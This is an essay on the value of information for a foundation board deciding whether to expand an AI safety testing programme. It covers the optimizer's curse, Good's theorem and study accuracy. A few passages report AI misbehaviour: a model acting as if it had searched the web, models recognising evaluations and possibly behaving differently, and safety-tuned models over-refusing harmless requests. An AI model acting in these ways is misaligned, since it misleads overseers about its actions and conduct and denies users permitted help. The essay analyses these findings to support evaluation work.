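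It is harder to say how far the near-even split applies to AI safety. Some differences make harm more likely. Most treatments go through laboratory work and smaller studies before a large trial, whereas a funder may expand an AI safety programme based on a pilot and some satisfied users. AI developers, unlike tumours, also deliberately change their behaviour in response to an intervention. Other differences make harm less likely. Many AI safety projects probably change very little, and a project that changes nothing does no harm beyond its cost. The alternative is also sometimes no safety work at all, which is easier to improve on than an established treatment.

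CAST studied people who had recently had heart attacks. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, doctors later applied its findings to patients with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence. If a result does not transfer safely from one group of heart patients to another, a funder should be cautious about applying one from cancer treatment to AI companies.

A starting probability of harm between 25% and 50% seems defensible for a programme with a believable and serious harm channel. The calculations below use 40%, a figure chosen by judgement.

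### What experts can add

Karnofsky bases his near-even odds on arguments, not on a count of projects that helped or harmed. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined alignment research that draws people away from a different approach that would have worked. He also argued that almost any AI policy either concentrates power or spreads it, and he sees serious danger in both. He expects people to overestimate how reliably good their own actions are.

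He works at Anthropic, which his wife co-founded, and has a large financial stake in the company. These ties give him a reason to think well of work on AI, so his doubts do not seem self-serving.

Wiblin's odds of 60 to 40 for the next few decades are closer to what the board needs than odds about the whole future, but they apply only if the work makes a difference. If there is an 80% chance that it makes none, the remaining 20% splits into a 12% chance of helping and an 8% chance of harming. An expert who puts the chance of harm at 40% and another who puts it at 8% may therefore agree, so the board has to ask each of them whether their figure assumes that the work makes a difference.

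Experts may also disagree. In 2021 Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, reported spending hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field. They agreed very little about which goals would do more good than harm, or even about whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because more people had joined the discussion.

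Disagreement like this limits how much weight the board should give any one confident expert. If half of a group are 90% sure that a law would help and the other half are 90% sure that it would harm, then half of them are badly wrong. Unless the board can tell which half, it should keep its probability of harm near 50%.

Open Philanthropy commissioned the think tank Rethink Priorities to find out more systematically what people in the field thought. For *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) approached 229 people in October and November 2022 and received 107 responses. They asked how respondents would feel about funding for each of 53 goals, all narrower than "reduce the risk from AI" but broader than a single project. They also asked about the risk of catastrophe, when transformative AI would arrive, and each respondent's overall plan for managing AI.

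The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it predates ChatGPT, which made AI a subject of everyday politics. More than half of the people approached did not respond, and they may have held different views. Its main question also can't supply a probability of harm, since someone who opposes funding a goal may think it wasteful rather than harmful. A funder who wants a usable number should ask each expert how likely the programme is to help, to make no real difference, and to do harm over a stated period, with the three probabilities adding up to 100%. The experts should answer before they hear one another's views.

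Agreement can mislead too, as it did with the heart drugs. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* (Leefmann, 2021) draws on a history of the case by the philosopher Bennett Holman. The American drug regulator and the drug companies held a conference to decide whether a trial could count suppressed heartbeats in place of deaths. The companies supported the cardiologist who led the panel, and most of the speakers favoured the companies' position. Many of the experts present disagreed, but the conference endorsed the heartbeat measure and left the impression that the profession was united. Even a leading supporter of the theory behind the drugs had warned that only a minority of patients needed them.

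The board should therefore ask who chose its experts and who pays them. In AI safety, the same few organisations often do both, since Coefficient Giving alone supplied about 70% of the money on Manifund's list for 2025. An adviser with no grant or job at stake has less reason to favour the programme, though they may not know it as well.

### Correcting for the way programmes are chosen

Suppose a funder compares three programmes, each of which would produce 10 units of benefit per $1 million. The estimate of each programme's benefit is independently and equally likely to be 20 units too high or 20 too low, so it is either 30 or −10. The estimates are right on average, but the funder picks the programme with the highest one, and there is a seven in eight chance that at least one of the three is 30. The highest estimate therefore averages 25 units (30 × 7/8 − 10 × 1/8), although the programme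 would produce only 10.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. It occurs in the example even though everyone was honest and careful, because the funder chose the programme partly for its merits and partly for the error in its estimate. The disappointment grows when the funder compares more programmes or uses rougher estimates.

Interested parties can add further bias. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of published trials, which found that new treatments did better in 56% of trials with government or non-profit sponsors and in 74% of those with commercial sponsors. Companies may choose better candidates to test, but they may also choose weaker comparisons or leave their failures unpublished. A charity estimating the benefits of its own programme faces similar temptations.

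Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what is normal for programmes of its kind, and to pull harder when the estimate is rougher. Suppose the true effects of similar programmes follow a bell curve with an average of 5 units per $1 million and a standard deviation of 20, which means that about two-thirds of them lie within 20 units of the average. About 40% of such programmes do harm. The foundation's staff estimate that expanding the tests would produce 60 units per $1 million, and the standard deviation of their errors is 40. The weight on their estimate is then

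20² / (20² + 40²) = 0.2

and the corrected estimate is 5 + 0.2 × (60 − 5) = 16 units. The table repeats the calculation for more and less accurate estimates. The uncorrected probability of harm treats the staff's estimate as the only evidence.

| Standard deviation of the estimate's error | Weight on the estimate | Corrected estimate (units per $1 million) | Probability of harm, uncorrected | Probability of harm, corrected |
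|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 33 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 40 | 0.20 | 16 | 7% | 19% |
| 80 | 0.06 | 8 | 23% | 34% |

Before the correction, the programme appears to deliver twice the required 30 units per $1 million. After it, the programme passes only if the staff's estimate is unusually accurate. When the estimate is very rough, the probability of harm stays close to the board's initial 40%, because the board has learned almost nothing from the staff's work.

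The probability of harm also depends on the starting figure. With an error of 40 units, a board that began at 25% would reach a 10% probability of harm, and one that began at 50% would reach 25%. The corrected benefit would be 23 units for the first board and 12 for the second, so neither would expand the programme on present evidence, even if they disagreed a good deal about the medical record.

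The board also needs to know roughly how large the staff's errors usually are. It can compare old estimates with what later happened, if anyone checked. Otherwise it can ask two teams to estimate the same programmes independently and compare the results. The gap between their estimates gives only a lower limit on the error, because it doesn't reveal mistakes that both teams share, such as a wrong assumption about how developers behave.

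## Calculating what it is worth to know the sign

How much the board should spend on finding out whether the tests help depends on how bad the wrong choice would be, as well as on the probability of harm. The usual starting point is an imaginary study that always gives the right answer.

The *value of perfect information* is the expected gain from learning the true net effect before choosing. Real studies are imperfect, so none can be worth more than this. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* treats it as the most anyone should pay for a survey or other investigation. The calculation takes a few minutes and can rule out an overpriced study before anyone designs it.

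### An example with two outcomes

Suppose the board thinks the effect of expanding depends on whether developers drop their own checks after a pass. Each $1 million of expansion does 100 units of good if they keep the checks and 80 units of damage if they drop them. The board keeps its starting 40% probability of harm and, for now, assigns zero value to leaving the money unspent.

If the board has to choose today, expanding is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28 units per $1 million. That is better than zero, so the board expands.

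Now suppose the board could learn whether the tests help or harm before deciding. There is a 60% chance that they help, in which case the board expands and gets 100 units, and a 40% chance that they harm, in which case it keeps its money and gets zero. Before learning the answer, the board can therefore expect 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60 units. Expanding on present evidence is worth 28 units, so the answer is worth 60 − 28 = 32 units per $1 million, slightly more than the expansion.

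A programme that would do either 100 or 20 units of good, with the same probabilities, has an expected value of 68. A board would expand it in either case, so learning which figure is true would leave the expected value at 68 and is worth nothing. Doctors reason the same way when they skip a test because no result would change the treatment.

### The general formula

Write *V* for the net effect and E[ ] for an expected value. A funder who chooses now gets E[*V*] by expanding or zero by not expanding, and takes the larger. A funder who knows *V* gets *V* when it is positive and zero when it is not. The difference is

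value of perfect information = E[max(*V*, 0)] − max(E[*V*], 0)

*V* equals a benefit *B* minus a harm *H*, where *B* is zero whenever the programme does harm and *H* is zero whenever it does good. This means that max(*V*, 0) equals *B*.

If E[*V*] is positive, the funder would expand without further information, and the formula becomes E[*B*] − (E[*B*] − E[*H*]) = E[*H*]. This is the probability of harm multiplied by its average size when it happens, or 0.4 × 80 = 32 in the example. All of the value comes from preventing harm, because the funder would have expanded a helpful intervention anyway.

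If E[*V*] is negative, the funder would not expand, and the formula reduces to E[*B*], the probability of helping multiplied by the average benefit. A more pessimistic board that saw only a 30% chance of helping would calculate an expected value of 30 − 56 = −26 units and reject the expansion. Knowing the sign would be worth 0.3 × 100 = 30 units to that board, because it would otherwise forgo the benefit of an intervention that helps.

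A funder who already leans towards expanding therefore does not need to settle how much good the programme might do, because only the probability and size of the harm affect the value of knowing the truth. If the foundation's staff doubled their estimate of the benefit to 200 units, that value would still be 32.

*The Value of Information in War* credits Ronald Howard of Stanford University with inventing this theory in 1966, but the calculation is older. *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) traces the solution for bell-shaped uncertainty to a 1959 book by Robert Schlaifer, who developed the subject further with Howard Raiffa in 1961. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, Schlaifer measured the value of information in expected money, Raiffa and Schlaifer measured it in expected utility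 (how much the decision-maker cares about each outcome), and Howard measured it as the most a person should pay for the information. The three measures agree for a funder who values every unit of good equally.

### When outcomes follow a bell curve

Most programmes could have many possible effects, not just two. If the funder's uncertainty follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, let *z* be the distance between the mean and zero, measured in standard deviations: *z* = |mean| / σ. When the mean is positive, harm begins where the outcome falls more than *z* standard deviations below it. Averaging the harm over that tail of the curve gives

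value of perfect information = σ[φ(*z*) − *z*(1 − Φ(*z*))]

where φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) is the share of the curve that lies below *z*. The same formula holds when the mean is negative, with benefit in place of harm.

| *z* | Probability that today's choice is wrong | Average cost of the mistake | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80σ | 0.399σ |
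| 1 | 16% | 0.53σ | 0.083σ |
| 2 | 2% | 0.37σ | 0.0085σ |

Bickel's example is an oil company that expects a new well to earn $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million, so that *z* is 0.5 and the chance of losing money is 31%. Perfect information about the well is worth $3.96 million. The company can buy a seismic survey for $2 million, but the survey is far from perfect, so it may not be worth its price.

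The same formula applies to the staff's estimate for the foundation's tests, which fell to 16 units per $1 million after correction. The remaining standard deviation is about 18, so *z* is 0.89, and knowing the truth is worth only 1.8 units, compared with 32 in the two-outcome example. A small part of this gap comes from the probability of harm, which is 19% for the staff's estimate and 40% in the two-outcome example. The rest comes from the size of the harm, which averages about 10 units when the tests backfire under the staff's bell curve, compared with the 80 units the board fears from dropped checks. The board should decide how bad a backfire would be before it argues any further about how likely one is.

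The shape of the uncertainty matters less. A bell curve with the same mean (28) and standard deviation (88) as the two-outcome example gives perfect information a value of 23 instead of 32, because many of its outcomes lie close to zero, where a wrong choice makes little difference. Whatever the shape, perfect information is never worth more than half a standard deviation.

### Why the value peaks when help and harm balance

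Further down the table, today's choice is less likely to be wrong, and the mistakes that remain are smaller. Both changes reduce the value of knowing the sign. Bickel cites a 1982 proof by Mehrez and Stulman of a more general result, that if the whole range of outcomes moves up or down without changing shape, perfect information is worth most when the decision-maker is indifferent between the two options.

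Scaling up and not scaling up are equally good when the expected benefit equals the expected harm, which can happen without even odds. If an intervention would do either 100 units of good or 80 of damage, the two are equal when the chance of helping is 44%, and knowing the sign is then worth 44 units. At a 90% chance of helping, it is worth 8. A programme that will almost certainly help can also be exactly balanced, if it has a 99% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 1% chance of doing 990 units of damage.

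If scaling up an intervention and not scaling it up are equally good on average, a funder who can't learn more might as well toss a coin. But if a study is possible, this is when it is most worth paying for.

Funders who are confident about the sign gain less from learning it, provided their confidence is justified. Suppose a board puts *z* at 2, but the true standard deviation is twice its estimate. Then *z* is really 1, and learning the sign is worth about twenty times what the board calculated. Small errors in σ matter little when *z* is near 0, but when *z* is far from 0 they can determine whether a study looks pointless.

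Even so, more uncertainty doesn't always make information more valuable, as Bickel notes, citing a 1974 result by Gould. If the programme worth 100 or 20 units were instead worth 110 or 5, the average would still be 68 and the range would be wider, but the funder would expand in either case.

So far a unit of harm has cancelled a unit of good, but many people think that someone who sets out to help has a special duty not to make things worse. If the board counts each unit of harm twice, expanding comes to 60 − 64 = −4, so it refuses, and knowing the sign is worth 60 units instead of 32. Bickel finds a milder effect for an oil company, where disliking risk raises the value of perfect information about the well from $3.96 million to $4.90 million. Disliking risk doesn't always raise that value, however. If the risky option is no better on average than the safe one, a company that dislikes risk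 will never pay more for perfect information than a company that is indifferent to risk, according to a 1985 proof by Mehrez that Bickel also cites.

### Comparing with the next-best use of the money

The foundation would not really leave the money unspent. It could fund other work that does 30 units of good per $1 million, the bar used earlier. Writing *b* for the value of the next-best use, the formula becomes

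value of perfect information = E[max(*V*, *b*)] − max(E[*V*], *b*)

In the two-outcome example, expanding is worth 28 units, just below the bar of 30, so the board would now spend the money elsewhere. If it knew the truth, it would expand when the tests help and fund the other work when they don't, for an expected 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 30 = 72 units. Knowing the truth is therefore worth 72 − 30 = 42 units. All of that value now comes from benefits the board would otherwise have missed, whereas before it came from preventing harm.

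The programme worth 100 or 20 units always helps, but 20 is below the bar, so knowing the truth about it is now worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 units. The bell-curve formula still works if *z* measures the distance from the mean to the bar instead of to zero. For the staff's corrected estimate, this change raises the value of knowing the truth from 1.8 units to 2.2.

A very high bar makes information worthless again. If the other work did 90 units of good, learning whether the tests help or harm would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it did 100, learning this would be worth nothing, since the tests couldn't beat the alternative even at their best. A funder that has never looked hard for the next-best use of its money will probably set the bar too low, and so may study programmes it should drop.

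### The size of the expansion

These values are for each $1 million. The foundation is considering $20 million, so knowing the sign is worth 20 × 42 = 840 units, as much good as $28 million would do if spent on the other work. The answer is worth more than the programme would cost because, if the tests help, $20 million spent on them does as much good as $67 million spent elsewhere, and without the answer the board would not fund them.

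A study's cost need not grow with the size of the expansion. Suppose that following the two developers for a year, to see what happens to their own checks, costs $2 million. If the planned expansion were only $1 million, even a perfect answer would be worth no more than $1.4 million, and the board should not buy the study. For a $20 million expansion, a perfect answer would be worth up to $28 million, fourteen times the study's cost. On the staff's narrower bell curve, though, that answer would be worth only about $1.5 million, and a perfect $2 million study would pay for itself only if the expansion exceeded about $27 million.

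Simple multiplication is reliable only if each extra $1 million has the same effect as the last. The twentieth developer to take the tests may benefit less than the second, and harm could grow faster than spending if the whole industry comes to treat a pass as proof of safety. A funder that plans a large expansion should estimate the benefit and harm at that size rather than multiply the pilot's figures.

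The calculation should also include other funders' spending if they are likely to copy the foundation's tests. Scared Straight was so cheap that a single prison had little reason to pay for a trial, but every jurisdiction that copied the program could have used the result.

### Good's theorem

None of these calculations gives a negative value. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that, under certain assumptions, this holds for any free observation, however unreliable. According to Pettigrew's statement of the result in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (2024), someone who can gather evidence at no cost before a decision should expect to do at least as well by gathering it, and strictly better if there is any chance that the evidence would make a different choice better.

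Suppose a study can have several results, and *e* stands for any one of them. Someone who chooses without the study has to pick one action for all the results together, and so gets the maximum of an average:

max over actions of Σ P(*e*) × E[action | *e*]

Someone who waits for the study can pick the best action for each result, and so gets an average of maximums:

Σ P(*e*) × max over actions of E[action | *e*]

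The second sum can't be smaller than the first, because picking the same action for every result is always allowed. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that can set different tax rules for each state. It can't do worse than one that must apply the same rules everywhere, because it could always give every state the same rules.

Others found the proof before Good. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) shows that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published closely related arguments in 1931. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published, and Leonard Savage proved it independently in 1954. Good acknowledged the influence of Raiffa and Schlaifer.

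The theorem is about averages, so true evidence can still mislead in a particular case. In Pettigrew's example, someone thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 units, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so they plan to stay in. Then they learn that it isn't raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so they go, but it turns out to be windy and they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have got by staying in. Even so, finding out whether it was raining would have raised their expected value from 8 to 9.3 before they knew the answer.

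### What the theorem assumes

Ahmed and Salow point out that information is free only if getting it takes no money or time and means missing no opportunities. Hardly any study of an AI safety programme meets this condition, if only because of the delay.

The theorem also assumes that people revise their credences correctly and act on them. Illinois legislators could have read the trials of Scared Straight before they passed their 2003 law, but the evidence did not help Chicago's pupils. If the foundation's board has already promised the testers their $20 million and would keep that promise whatever a study found, the study has no value for this decision.

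Another condition is that gathering the information must not change what the options are worth. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who can first read a summary of the novel's plot. The summary is free and accurate, but it spoils the novel. Similarly, a researcher who asks developers whether they have cut back their own checks since passing the tests could give them the idea of doing so.

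Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger exception, in which a person can't tell exactly what they have learned. They imagine a clock face with 60 unmarked positions. A glance narrows the hand down to three neighbouring positions, with the true one in the middle. Someone can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the position is odd, or the same price for a bet on even. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so the evidence favours the losing bet. This happens at every position, so a person who knows this should refuse to look. Philosophers disagree about whether eyesight really works this way. A funder has less reason to worry, because a study's results are normally written down and the board can tell them apart.

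### When other people react

Good's proof concerns a single decision-maker whose knowledge doesn't affect how the rest of the world behaves. But developers, governments and attackers may act differently once they expect somebody to be better informed. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) prove in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that extra information can harm a player in almost any game, unless something restricts how the game may change. In their simplest example, moving first is an advantage, and the second player does worse if they can see the first player's move.

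The harm can occur even when nobody else sees the information. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a defender can guess which of two equally likely situations is real, or decline to guess. A wrong guess loses 10 units, so an uninformed defender declines. The attacker picks the move that works best against a defender who declines, and the defender ends up with 3 units. If an AI system privately told the defender which situation was real, and the attacker kept the same move, the defender would guess correctly and get 4. But the attacker, who can't see the advice but knows that the defender has an adviser, expects a correct guess and switches to the other move, which leaves the defender with 2. The defender would do better with an adviser that could commit in advance to saying nothing.

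Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found a similar effect in a model of AI development. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can gain ground by dropping safety precautions, at the risk of a disaster if it wins. Suppose there are two teams, each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster, and differences in skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution. The model's formulas then give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. Two teams that learn they are nearly equal in capability have a strong reason to drop precautions.

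That result depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to the model. Public knowledge still does harm when rivals learn that they are close, but it helps when they learn that they are far apart and ease off. They find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when a small lead almost guarantees victory, but safer in less decisive races. They also warn against relying too much on any one model, including their own, and the two papers' opposite recommendations support that warning.

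The foundation should also include reactions to the finding in its calculation. Suppose that a finding of harm would become public and lead a government to abandon a useful law on AI testing, causing a loss of *D* units for each $1 million of the planned expansion. With the alternative again set at zero, learning the sign is worth 32 − 0.4*D* units, or 12 units if *D* is 50. If *D* is more than 80, publicity would do more harm than the board would prevent by acting on the finding. The board should then not commission the study unless it can change who learns the result or how they are likely to respond.

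## Estimating what a real study would reveal

A study that follows two developers for a year can give the wrong answer, because the researchers might pick an unusual year or overlook checks that have moved to another team. It is therefore worth less than the 32 units per $1 million that the board would gain from certainty. The *value of a study* is the expected gain from seeing its result before choosing. To calculate it, the board lists the study's possible results, works out how each would change its probabilities and which choice would then be best, and averages the gains, weighted by how likely each result is.

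### A study that is right 80% of the time

The board still sees a 60% chance that the tests do 100 units of good per $1 million and a 40% chance that they do 80 units of damage. Leaving the money unspent counts as zero. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of giving the right answer, whether the tests help or harm.

The study can give a favourable result either because the tests help and the study is right (0.6 × 0.8 = 48%) or because they harm and the study is wrong (0.4 × 0.2 = 8%). The chance of a favourable result is therefore 56%, and if the study gives one, the probability that the tests help is 48/56, or 86%. The same arithmetic gives the row for an unfavourable result.

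| Result | Chance of this result | Revised probability of helping | Value of expanding (units per $1 million) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 56% | 86% | 74.3 | Expand |
| Unfavourable | 44% | 27% | −30.9 | Keep the money |

With the study, the board can expect 0.56 × 74.3 + 0.44 × 0 = 41.6 units. Without it, the board would expand and expect 28. The study is worth the difference, 13.6 units per $1 million, which is less than half the value of a perfect answer.

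A study that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because the board would expand whatever the result. An unfavourable result would lower the probability that the tests help from 60% to 50%, but expanding would still have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 10 units.

### The accuracy threshold

Let *a* be the study's accuracy. If the board obeys an unfavourable result, it avoids damage worth 0.4 × 80 × *a* = 32*a* units on average, but it also loses benefits worth 0.6 × 100 × (1 − *a*) = 60(1 − *a*) units when the result is wrong. Obeying pays only if

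32*a* > 60(1 − *a*), or *a* > 60/92 ≈ 65%

The study is worth zero below that threshold and 92*a* − 60 units above it, where each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.92 units.

The threshold depends on how strongly the funder already favors one option. If the other work does 30 units of good per $1 million, as in the earlier comparison, expanding and not expanding are almost equally good, and the threshold falls to 51%. The study that was right 60% of the time is now worth 7.6 units per $1 million, and the one that was right 80% of the time is worth 24.8. For a $20 million expansion, the studies are worth 152 and 496 units. The $2 million spent on a study would have done 60 units of good in the other work, so even the weaker study is worth buying if the delay loses less than the remaining 92 units. *Value of Information* (2017) calls a study's value minus its cost the "expected net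 benefit of sampling" and recommends choosing the sample size that makes it largest.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which mistakes a study makes. Suppose the alternative is valued at zero and two studies are each right 80% of the time. The first never mistakes a helpful programme for a harmful one but catches only half of the harmful ones, and it is worth 16 units. The second catches every harmful programme but mistakes a third of the helpful ones for harmful, and it is worth only 12. False alarms reduce a study's value more than missed harms in this example because the programme is more likely to help than to harm, and does more good when it helps than damage when it harms.

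### How often real studies get the direction right

*The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020) uses results from 23,747 randomised medical trials. It estimates that the typical trial had only a 13% chance of a statistically significant result, given the true size of its effect. Even so, the fitted distribution implies that a trial's estimate has the correct sign about 79% of the time. Errors in sign occur mostly when the true effect is close to zero, where they do little damage, so a trial of something that did 100 units of good or 80 of harm would usually have a better than 79% chance of getting the sign right. But the calculation assumes that the trials are unbiased, and it covers only the effect on each trial's own patients.

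Applying a result in a different setting is harder. The economist Eva Vivalt gathered 635 papers on 20 kinds of development programme, such as cash transfers to poor families, and examined how well one study predicts the effect in another. Collins's *Generalisability* reports that the prediction had the right sign 61% of the time, below the board's threshold of 65%. Vivalt's earlier slides, *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, put the figure at 67%, just above it. If a board's choice depends on that difference, it should not rely on either number.

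A study's result may also fail to hold when the intervention is expanded. *Eva Vivalt’s research suggests social science findings don’t generalize* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) reports that small studies by charities often looked promising, but the programmes did considerably worse when governments expanded them. If a study has an 80% chance of being right about the foundation's two developers, and the rest of the industry has an 80% chance of responding in the same direction, the study has a 68% chance of being right about the industry (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). This lowers the study's value from 13.6 units to 2.6.

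OpenAI has measured how often safety tests predict the direction of a change in its own models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They compared these counts with the newer model's behaviour after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI's older tests also covered, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests, which used prompts that had made previous models misbehave. When the researchers used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent private ones, they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better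 63.9% of the time.

| Kind of evidence | Direction right | Value at that accuracy (units per $1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical trial, for its own patients | 79% | 13 |
| Development study, applied elsewhere | 61% | 0 |
| Simulated release, recent private conversations | 84% | 17 |
| Older tests with difficult prompts | 54% | 0 |
| Simulated release, old public conversations | 64% | 0 |

The last column shows what the board would gain from a study of its own programme if that study were as reliable as each kind of evidence. OpenAI's question was much narrower than the board's, since a programme can do harm even if the model it tested misbehaves less often. Some of the method's predictions were also far off. GPT-5.4 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, 21 times as often as the researchers had predicted. The researchers add that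 a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations.

### When the effect could be any size

If the programme's effect could take many values, the board needs to know how far a study is likely to move its estimate. Let σ be the standard deviation of the board's uncertainty before the study, and *s* the standard deviation of the study's error. As in the correction for overoptimistic estimates, the board should give the result a weight of σ²/(σ² + *s*²). Before the study, the board expects the result to vary around its present estimate with a standard deviation of √(σ² + *s*²), because both the true effect and the study's error are unknown. Multiplying the two gives the standard deviation of the change in the board's estimate:

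*m* = σ²/√(σ² + *s*²)

The value of the study then has the same form as the value of perfect information, with *m* in place of σ:

value of a study = *m*[φ(*z*) − *z*(1 − Φ(*z*))], where *z* = |mean| / *m*

*Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models* (Chávez and Henrion, 2013) calculates *m* differently. It subtracts the variance that will remain after the study from the variance before it, then takes the square root. *m* equals σ for a perfect study, which leaves no variance, and zero for a study that leaves the variance unchanged.

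The table uses the bell curve that matches the running example, with a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 88.

| Study's error (*s*) | Typical change in the estimate (*m*) | Value of the study (units per $1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 23 |
| 44 | 79 | 19 |
| 88 | 62 | 13 |
| 176 | 39 | 5.5 |
| 352 | 21 | 0.9 |
| 704 | 11 | 0.02 |

A larger error makes a study less valuable because the result moves the estimate less, and so is less likely to move it past zero, where the choice changes.

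A study with a large enough error is worth little even when the stakes are high. Suppose a programme might affect the next thousand years, and its effect has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 million units. Perfect information would be worth about 399,000 units. If the only available study has an error of a trillion units, *m* is 1 unit and the study is worth 0.4 units.

The same table shows how large a study should be. Suppose the researchers learn about the tests from individual model releases, and one release gives an error of 352. If releases are independent, the error halves each time the number of releases quadruples. The first release is worth 0.9 units. The next three add about 1.5 each, the next twelve about 0.65 each, and the 48 after that only 0.13 each. Extra data becomes more valuable at first, because a very small study rarely changes the decision, and less valuable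 later. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) describes this pattern in experiments on Netflix's users.

Netflix can still run many small experiments, because even a small share of its users is a lot of people. The foundation has only two developers. Releases from the same developer share managers and policies, so sixteen releases from the two companies may contain little more information than two releases would. A board that can afford only half of each of two studies may do better to pay for one in full.

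More data also doesn't reduce an error that affects every observation. For example, developers may keep up their checks because they know researchers are watching. AI models can cause a similar problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that a test may not predict a model's behaviour in use if the model recognises the test and acts on that knowledge. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use, it classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If such an error has a standard deviation of 88 units, the foundation's study would be worth no more than 13 units even if it covered a thousand releases.

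### What researchers can measure and what matters

Researchers may be able to measure one part of a programme's effect very well and another part hardly at all. Suppose the foundation's tests have an expected net effect of 5 units per $1 million. The measurable part, such as the number of dangers that developers catch over the next two years, has a standard deviation of 10. The remote part, such as the effect on governments and on the course of AI over several decades, has a standard deviation of 100 and is independent of the measurable part.

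A perfect study of the measurable part has an *m* of 10, so *z* is 0.5 and the study is worth 2.0 units. Knowing both parts would raise *m* to √(10² + 100²) = 100.5, which lowers *z* to 0.05 and makes the answer worth 38 units. The perfect study therefore captures about 5% of the possible value. A larger sample can't improve on this, because the 2.0 units already assume perfect knowledge of the measurable part.

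If the measurable part turns out 15 units worse than expected, the board's estimate falls to −10 and it should stop, although the probability that the programme does harm is still only 54%. If the measurable part turns out 10 units better than expected, the board should expand, even though the probability of harm is still 44%. The study improves the average decision a little but leaves the board nearly as unsure as before whether the tests help. It may still be worth buying, since a gain of 2 units per $1 million comes to 40 units on a $20 million expansion.

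These figures change a great deal if the two parts are correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, each unit by which the measurable part exceeds expectations raises the expected remote effect by 2 units, and the perfect study is worth almost 10 units instead of 2. With a correlation of −0.1, each measured gain lowers the expected remote effect by the same amount, so the study is worthless. At −0.2, a better measured result implies a worse expected effect overall. A board that doesn't realise this and expands whenever the measured result looks good enough will get about zero on average, when it would have got 5 by expanding without the study.

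Such negative relationships do occur. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Models that scored better at refusing harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too. Safety work may also prevent useful warnings, as in the Sydney example, and *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* suggests that such warnings could prompt governments to act. If the foundation's tests prevent a small incident that would have led to a good law, preventing it produces both the measured benefit and the remote loss of the law.

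Even the effects a study can measure may depend on which benchmark it uses. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks meant to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked models quite differently, with some correlations close to zero or negative. A popular test of social bias agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. Desai and colleagues don't take weak agreement as proof that the benchmarks are bad, because "bias" or "refusal" may cover several separate things. But a funder who sees a programme improve one score can't assume that it would improve another with the same label.

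*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) attributes part of the cause to measuring by a "proxy of a proxy". Researchers replace a broad worry with a set of prompts, then replace the model's answers with a number. In that review, 68% of the benchmarks tested only single exchanges, although people usually rely on AI systems over longer periods. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that data from real use, such as clicks, retention and completed tasks, shows whether a system serves the company that runs it, which may not be the same as serving its users.

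### Choosing which question to study

The board has a list of harm channels and can't study them all. It could rank them by how uncertain each one is, but that would favour channels that no study can measure. It could rank them by how easy they are to study, but then it might pay for precise answers that change nothing. The calculation above allows for both. The board can work through it in this order:

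1. Estimate the programme's overall expected effect, after a review of what researchers already know.
2. For each channel, estimate how widely its contribution could vary (σ) and how large the error of an affordable study would be (*s*).
3. Calculate *m* for each study, then its value.
4. Multiply by the size of the expansion and subtract the study's cost.

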